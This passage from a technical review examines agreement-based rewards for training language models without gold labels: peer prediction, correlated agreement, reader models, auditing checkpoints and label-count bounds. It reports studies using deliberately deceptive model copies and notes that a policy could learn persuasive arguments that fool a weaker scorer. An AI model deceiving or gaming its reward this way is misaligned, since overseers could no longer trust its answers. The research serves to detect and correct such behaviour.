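The bare right answer matches the weak model's answer 60% of the time, so it reveals little about that answer. Its reward is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.020. Imitation matches 80% of the time, and its reward is almost ten times as large. With the remark, the scorer can predict a 90% chance of a match on ordinary questions and a 30% chance on traps. The strong model's reward is then 0.368 on ordinary questions and 0.082 on traps, or 0.225 on average.

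If the policy gives only bare answers, peer prediction has the same fault as the agreement reward. On a trap question, the right answer gets an average reward of −0.10, and the wrong one gets 0.06 from the same scorer. The order reverses when the policy also remarks on whether other models tend to miss the question. "Drive, but many models miss this one" then gets 0.08, and "walk" presented as the answer to an ordinary question gets −0.07.

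The reward favors the truth only if the answers include reasons and the scorer can use them. If the scorer ignores the remark, the reward falls back to 0.020 and imitation earns more.

Even with a capable scorer, a policy can report the popular answer, add whether weak models are 90% or 70% likely to give it, and get the same 0.225 reward as for reporting the true answer. Both reports carry the same information about the target. Because the reward depends on how well a report predicts the weak models, it favors the true answer only if the scorer takes reports as honest claims about the question. Training the scorer alongside the policy could remove that advantage, since both might settle on reporting the popular answer.

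### What the experiments tested

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, then tried to repair the damage without gold labels. Four copies of the same 8B model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a pool of about 37,000 across 85 subjects. SmolLM-135M, with 0.135 billion parameters, scored the answers. The researchers paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and used 120,000 pairs to train the damaged model with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the other.

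The training restored most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on a judge model's ratings, even when the judge had seven billion parameters. This is good evidence that a tiny scorer can help supervise a much larger model. It is weaker evidence about how the method treats correct answers that only a minority gives, because three of the four copies were honest and as capable as the policy, so true answers were probably in the majority. Training an undamaged Llama model this way hardly changed it, so the method recovered a lost ability but did not clearly add a new one.

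The experiments compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model and tested how well the scores predicted which answers were honest. The scored models had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the scorers had between 0.135 and 7 billion. Peer prediction generally got better as the scorer became smaller relative to the models it scored, and it still worked when they were more than 100 times its size. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size.

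Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the scorer to a juror. A weak juror relies on a witness more than a capable juror, who can work out most of the answer alone, so honest testimony helps the weak juror more and false testimony does more damage. The pattern had exceptions. When Qwen2.5-7B gave both answers, a half-billion-parameter scorer gave the honest one a higher reward on 80% of questions, but a 3-billion-parameter scorer did so on only 44%.

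Detecting deception is easier than detecting mistakes. The researchers also measured how well each score correlated with whether the answer was correct, for models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters in the scorer or judge | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

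Even a good score tends to correlate only weakly with whether an answer is right, but the negative correlations matter. With the largest scorer, wrong answers received higher rewards on average than right ones. When the researchers averaged rewards and accuracy by domain, the correlation between them was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A developer who uses peer prediction should use gold labels from the same subject to choose the scorer, since neither a scorer's size nor its general quality is a safe guide.

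The closest test of whether peer prediction rewards a lone right answer used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, with one, two or three of them deceptive. A 7-billion-parameter scorer rewarded the honest copies more when there was one deceiver, but rewarded the deceivers more when there were two or three. With a 0.36-billion-parameter scorer, a copy got a higher reward, averaged over the questions, by being honest than it would have by deceiving, even with three deceivers. This is the best sign so far that peer prediction can reward a truthful minority, but these deceivers had been asked to invent falsehoods. Weak models with a common misconception give the same wrong answer with similar reasons, which probably makes their answers easier to predict by imitating them.

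Other checks used models from different families or included one that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. Smaller scorers still did better, so peer prediction seems to detect more than similarity between honest copies. But no experiment trained a policy on rewards from references weaker than the policy.

### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Peer prediction subtracts the probability that the target would have given its answer anyway. Correlated agreement, a simpler reward described in *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2021), makes a similar correction by counting matches. It takes the agreement between the policy and the reference on a question and subtracts the agreement between the policy's answer to one randomly chosen question and the reference's answer to another.

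In the paper's example, the reference answers four questions 1, 1, 1, 0 and the policy copies it exactly. Ordinary agreement is 1. A random answer from the policy matches a random answer from the reference with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, so the corrected reward is 1 − 0.625 = 0.375. A policy that always answers 1 has an ordinary agreement of 0.75, but its chance agreement is also 0.75, so its corrected reward is 0. Correlated agreement removes the reward for giving the same popular answer to every question.

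This reward still favors a wrong answer that matches the references over a correct one that doesn't. Suppose the references say yes to half of all questions, and on one question they wrongly say yes. The policy earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on average for answering "yes" and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 for correctly answering "no". If the references say yes at that rate, copying them on every question also earns more than any other strategy.

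With GRPO, the correction changes even less. If the developer subtracts the average chance agreement instead of one random draw, the matching answer to a yes/no question still gets the higher of two rewards, so normalizing them gives the same advantages as plain agreement. On open-ended mathematics problems, chance agreement is close to zero, so subtracting it changes little.

Wang and colleagues also prove that, when errors are random, the corrected reward still favors right answers on average if the false-positive and false-negative rates add up to less than 1, which makes the multiplier from Gupta and Joshi's review positive.

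In the 1,000-question example, 250 of the policy's 800 right answers get 0 and 60 of its 200 wrong answers get 1. These error rates are 31% and 30%, so the multiplier is 0.39 and the reward appears to favor right answers. But the proof assumes that the error rates don't depend on the question. On yes/no questions that the references always get wrong, both rates are 100%, so the multiplier is −1 and the reward favors wrong answers, even though the average multiplier is positive.

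### Reading the solutions instead of counting them

A developer can also replace the vote with a model that reads every solution and writes its own answer, which becomes the target. *Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the policy from before training for this. The policy writes eight solutions, the copy reads them and tries to reconcile their differences, and each of the policy's samples earns a reward of 1 if it matches the copy's final answer. The copy doesn't see the question, partly so that it won't solve the problem again.

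On MATH-500, the copy disagreed with the majority on 4.8% of questions for Qwen 3 4B and was right in 86% of those cases. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 7.4% and 82%. The Qwen figures imply a net gain of about four points over voting. On about 1% of questions, the copy was right when all eight solutions were wrong, which no way of counting votes could achieve. In one such case, the solutions contained different arithmetic slips, and the copy put together a correct calculation from them.

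These gains come from reading several solutions. When Qwen read only one solution, its accuracy was 80%, barely better than the 79% accuracy of the solution itself. When it read eight, its accuracy was 85%, compared with 81% for the majority answer.

The advantage was smaller when the method was used as a training reward. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 42% on MATH-500 to 56% with written targets and 53% with majority-vote targets. Each figure has a standard error of two points, so the difference between the two kinds of target could be chance. Progress also slowed once the policy's solutions became similar, because the copy had few disagreements left to resolve.

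The method also works when there is no final answer to compare. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, the copy writes a reference response and turns it into at least five yes/no criteria, such as whether a response recommends seeing a doctor. GPT-4o then checks each sample against the criteria, and the reward is the share that the sample meets. Llama's score rose from 0.29 to 0.38. In a separate comparison, training with a weaker checker, an 8-billion-parameter model, led to a score of 0.48, compared with 0.54 for a 70-billion-parameter one.

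Reading could help a correct minority answer, because the reader can weigh the arguments as well as the votes. If seven of eight solutions to the car wash question end in "walk" and the other includes the argument that the car has to be there, a reader could choose "drive", but only if it recognizes the better argument. In Jayalath and colleagues' tests, the copy was as strong as the untrained policy, yet Llama, the weakest of the three models on MATH-500, gained nothing over a majority vote when it read its own solutions. A reader weaker than the policy may do no better, and the policy could learn to write arguments that persuade it.

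*The Majority is not always right* (2025) trains the reader itself with reinforcement learning, for cases where only a few solutions contain the right answer. It reports better results from starting with a reasoning model and carefully balancing the training examples. A developer with weak references would have to train a second model, probably with gold labels for some of the training questions.

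## Checking whether a trained model was held back

An agreement reward rises whether the policy is improving or copying its references' mistakes, so a developer needs some questions with known answers to tell which is happening. This audit set should be kept out of training and should resemble the training questions, including the types that the references tend to get wrong.

### Before training

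The developer puts each audit question to the policy 16 times, with the same sampling settings as in training, and records what each reference and their consensus answer. Suppose there are 400 questions, with the proportions of the earlier 1,000-question example:

| | Consensus right | Consensus wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Policy right | 220 | 100 |
| Policy wrong | 20 | 60 (24 with the same wrong answer) |

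The policy is 80% accurate and the consensus is 60% accurate, each with a margin of error of four or five percentage points. The developer should also score each reference separately, because one that beats the consensus may be a better source of rewards.

The policy could lose its 100 correct minority answers, but mostly on questions where it sometimes gives the references' wrong answer. The 16 samples help find these questions but will miss some, since a wrong answer with a 5% chance per sample has a 44% chance of not appearing in any of the 16.

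The table also sets a limit on the reward. A correct minority answer gets no reward, and the policy has one on 25% of questions, so its average training reward can't exceed 0.75 unless it loses some of those answers. With 400 questions, the 25% is uncertain by about four points, so 0.80 is a safer threshold for concluding that it has lost some. A reward below 0.75 doesn't rule out such losses, because the policy can lose correct answers long before its reward reaches that level.

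### During training

The developer repeats the audit at regular checkpoints. Suppose agreement with the references rises from 61% to 70% of audit questions while accuracy stays at 80%. The policy now matches the references on 36 more questions, which could happen in at least two ways. It may have learned 18 right answers from the references and swapped 18 of its correct minority answers for their wrong ones. Or it may have replaced 36 of its own wrong answers with the references' wrong answers, in which case it lost no correct answers.

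On the questions that the references get wrong, the policy's agreement with them rises from 24 matches to 42 in the first case and 60 in the second. The number of these questions that the policy answers correctly falls from 100 to 82 in the first case but stays at 100 in the second. A developer should therefore track both agreement and accuracy on these questions.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show how close the policy is to losing a right answer. If the policy goes from three right samples out of 16 on a question to none, its most common answer is wrong both times, but the reward can no longer directly reinforce the right one. Counting the audit questions with at least one right sample shows this loss.

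### When correct answers disappear

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* followed individual problems through self-voting runs. It counted a problem as degraded if the share of correct samples started at 50% or more and later fell by more than 20 percentage points, and as learned if the share rose from below 15% to at least 50%. Across three models and two benchmarks, 21.6% of problems were degraded and 0.7% were learned.

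That ratio exaggerates the harm, because a problem that falls from 80% to 55% counts as degraded while one that rises from 30% to 90% falls into neither category. The shares also don't fit the paper's accuracy figures. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, the paper reports that 53.8% of problems degraded, by 63 points on average. Together with the other categories, that would limit the model's final accuracy to about 45%, but the paper reports a rise from 43.9% to 52.1%. The pattern over time is more useful than the exact shares.

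On the problems that this model got wrong by the end of training, the right answer won about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none in the last third. The paper calls the early period, when the right answer can still win, the correct-answer extinction window. During this window, a problem's majority answer often changes from one step to the next. The flip rate is the share of the last five steps in which the majority answer changed, and calculating it doesn't require gold labels. For the Llama model, 41.1% of samples were right while the flip rate was high, compared with 3.3% after it fell sharply.

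The paper's method, TTRL-Guard, uses the flip rate to decide when to change a problem's training. While the majority answer is still changing, the method shrinks the problem's updates and gives a small reward to any other answer that has at least a quarter of the samples. It treats a problem as high-risk if its flip rate has ever exceeded 0.3 and one answer has since averaged more than half of the samples over five steps. It then skips that problem's update 70% of the time.

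On MATH-500, TTRL-Guard cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0% for the Llama model, and accuracy rose from 52.1% to 57.3%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share fell from 15.8% to 5.4%, but accuracy rose by only one point. The flip rate doesn't distinguish problems that settled on a right answer from those that settled on a wrong one, so the method also skips some that settled correctly. The researchers warn that the settings may need tuning for each dataset.

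Targets from fixed references never flip, so a developer who uses them would have to track the policy's own majority answer instead. The developer would look for questions where the policy first disagreed with the consensus, then switched to its answer and stayed there. Some of these switches are improvements. But in the audit table, the policy is right in 100 disagreements and the consensus in 20, so switching regardless of which was right would lose five right answers for each one gained.

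### Most questions are settled early

*The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied how soon self-voting settles on an answer. The models answered ten-option MMLU-Pro questions with a single letter and no reasoning, and a question counted as decided once one letter reached 95% probability. In the groups of 64 questions that the researchers kept training for 300 steps, no other answer overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 decided questions.

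The winner usually emerges from a short race between the two most likely answers, which depends on which letters the model happens to sample in the first steps. If each answer had its own independent score, the runner-up would win with probability

1 − Φ(gap / (σ√η))

The gap is the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, η is the effective step size, σ measures the sampling noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the leading answer starts at 40% and the runner-up at 35%, the gap is 0.13. With σ = 0.44, which is typical of the paper's simulations, the runner-up wins 17% of the time when η is 0.1 and about 0.1% of the time when η is 0.01.

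This formula predicted real training badly because an update to one answer also moves the scores of the others. Hwang and colleagues measured these side effects before training and included them in a simulation of the race. The simulation predicted the winners better than a statistical model they had fitted directly to the outcomes.

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, when the leader was wrong and the runner-up was right, the right answer won 19% of runs with four samples per step and 12% with 32. Larger groups have less sampling noise, so a correct runner-up is less likely to overtake the leader. In groups of 64, the leader won 68% of the time when the model trained on many questions together and 83% when it trained on each question alone.

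A developer who uses self-voting should therefore audit the first checkpoints closely, because by the end of training it is too late to correct the model's answers to most questions. Hwang and colleagues suggest using their predictions to find the questions whose answers haven't settled, and using gold labels on those. They didn't test long reasoning or free-form answers, where answers may take longer to settle.

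With fixed references, the target doesn't depend on the policy's votes, so there is no such race. If the references are wrong, the policy may end up wrong even on a question it now gets right 95% of the time.

### When the reward stops rising

Rahman and colleagues found that how long a model's reward keeps rising is a good sign of how much it is learning. They define the saturation step as the first step at which the average reward reaches 99% of its highest value in the run. The table shows their results from training three models on only eight math questions with gold labels.

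| Model | Saturation step | MATH-500 gain by then | Largest further gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points | 1.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 points | 0.9 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points | −1.9 points |

Almost all the improvement came before saturation, and the model that saturated fastest learned least. Models that saturated faster also tolerated fewer wrong labels. Unlike Llama, the Qwen models kept most of their gains on math and science when up to 70% of the labels were wrong.

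The researchers link fast saturation to memorizing answers. When they had another model judge the reasoning behind correct math answers, much less of Llama's reasoning supported its conclusions. A developer can do a similar check by reading some of the policy's newly correct solutions.

The highest reward is known only when a run ends, so during training a developer can only look for a plateau. Rahman and colleagues recommend stopping if both the reward and accuracy on other tests are flat. A sudden jump in reward is also a warning sign. With self-voting, Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions, then collapsed after about 500 steps as it converged on a single output that agreed with itself.

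### After training

Suppose the policy gets 320 of the 400 audit questions right before training and 340 after. Training repaired 30 wrong answers and broke 10 right ones.

The sign test checks whether chance could explain the gain. If training had no effect on accuracy, each of the 40 changed answers would be equally likely to be a repair or a break. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would then happen about 0.2% of the time (p ≈ 0.002), so the improvement is probably real. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about two to eight points. With only 100 audit questions and the same rates, the split would be about 8 to 2 (p = 0.11), too weak to rely on.

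The developer should then separate the changes by whether the references were right:

| | Consensus right | Consensus wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Policy right before training | 220 | 100 |
| Repaired | 18 | 12 |
| Broken | 2 | 8 |
| Policy right after training | 236 | 104 |

Suppose the eight broken answers in the last column all match the references' wrong answers. The policy has then lost 8% of its correct minority answers but less than 1% of the right answers it shared with the references. The 12 repairs in the same column can't come from copying, because the references were wrong on those questions. So the policy learned to answer some questions that its references got wrong, but it was also pulled toward their mistakes on others.

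The references may not have caused all eight losses. Questions that they get wrong tend to be harder, and any model can choose a tempting wrong answer. The developer can check by training the same starting policy with self-voting. If that run also loses about eight answers in the same way, the references probably made no difference. If it loses two, the references probably caused most of the other six losses.

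Reading the eight questions also helps. They are only 2% of the audit set, but if they all resemble the car wash question, the policy may have lost most of its right answers to questions of that type.

Some answers change only because the policy samples at random. Comparing the most common of 16 sampled answers to each question reduces this noise, and auditing the untrained policy twice shows how much noise remains. A developer who used the audit set to pick the best checkpoint also needs fresh labeled questions for the final test, because the best of many checkpoints scores high partly by luck.

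### The baselines a claim needs

A higher score after training has several possible explanations, and each of these comparisons rules one out.

| Baseline | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The untrained policy, with a good prompt | Whether training improved anything |
| Self-voting from the same start | Whether the policy needed references at all |
| The references' consensus | Whether the policy did more than copy the vote |
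| The best single reference | Whether one of the references would have been good enough |
| Training on gold labels | How much accuracy the references' errors cost |

Self-voting is a baseline that is easy to leave out but often hard to beat, as it was for the image models trained with a weaker partner. The baselines for a Qwen policy should also include a run with random rewards.

Training on gold labels may need fewer labels than it seems to. For the two Qwen models in Rahman and colleagues' table, training on eight questions worked about as well on math as training on 2,048, measured at the step where the smaller run saturated. Llama needed at least 512 questions to generalize well. The researchers also used gold labels to select questions of suitable difficulty, so they used more than eight labels in total. If a developer can get similar gains from a few dozen labels, an agreement reward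 has to beat those gains to be worth using.

Suppose training with gold labels would raise the example policy's accuracy to 88%, or 352 right answers. Training with the agreement reward produced 12 fewer, and the eight answers the policy lost because of the references would explain up to two thirds of that gap.

### Why some gold labels are unavoidable

When the policy and its references disagree, their answers alone don't show which side is right. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a version of this for a developer choosing between weak supervisors, and calculate how many gold labels are enough to solve the problem.

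The answers are numbers, and error is the average squared difference from the truth. The student learns by a fixed linear rule, such as fitting the last layer of a frozen network, so training it on a mixture of two supervisors' labels gives the same mixture of the students trained on each supervisor alone. Such a student learns only those supervisor errors that it can represent. In one example, the supervisors' average error is 5 in two different situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

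In the main example, each question has three features, u, z and v, and each is +1 or −1 at random. The student can use u and z but not v. One supervisor answers 2u + z + v and the other answers −2u + z − v, so their students learn 2u + z and −2u + z. The right answer is either u/2 + v or its negative, −u/2 − v.

| | Error if the truth is u/2 + v | Error if the truth is −u/2 − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
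| Student trained on supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student trained on supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

If the truth is u/2 + v, training on supervisor 1's labels produces a student worse than supervisor 1, so the developer should use supervisor 1 directly. If it is the opposite, the student improves on supervisor 1 by three points. The best mixture of labels also changes, from five parts supervisor 1 and three parts supervisor 2 to three parts supervisor 1 and five parts supervisor 2. The questions, the supervisors' answers and every student the developer could train are identical in both cases, so the developer can't tell which case holds, even with unlimited unlabeled data.

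The same example shows why one baseline can't replace another. A student trained on an equal mixture of the two supervisors has an error of 2.25 in both cases. It beats the better supervisor, which has an error of 3.25, but only matches the mixture. A student trained on gold labels would have an error of 1.

The number of labels needed to choose a mixture depends on the number of supervisors, m, and doesn't grow with the size of the student. With n labels, the expected extra error compared with the best mixture is at most V(m − 1)/n, where V is an upper limit on the average squared value of a gold label. In the example V is 2.25, so 45 labels keep the expected extra error at or below 0.05. Without labels, no method can guarantee an extra error below 0.25, which is the equal mixture's extra error.

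Deciding whether a student will improve on a supervisor takes four times as many labels when the gain is half as large. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 labels were enough to get every decision right 90% of the time when the decisions all depended on the same unknown quantity. When the decisions were independent, the number of labels needed rose from 175 for two supervisors to 749 for 256 supervisors.

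These counts are only a rough guide for an agreement reward, which trains a whole network on answers that are right or wrong, and Li and Cai tested them only on synthetic data. The need for labels doesn't depend on the assumptions behind the counts, because changing which answer is right doesn't change the unlabeled outputs of any kind of student. A developer without labels has to assume that the policy is right more often than its references, and an audit set can test that assumption.
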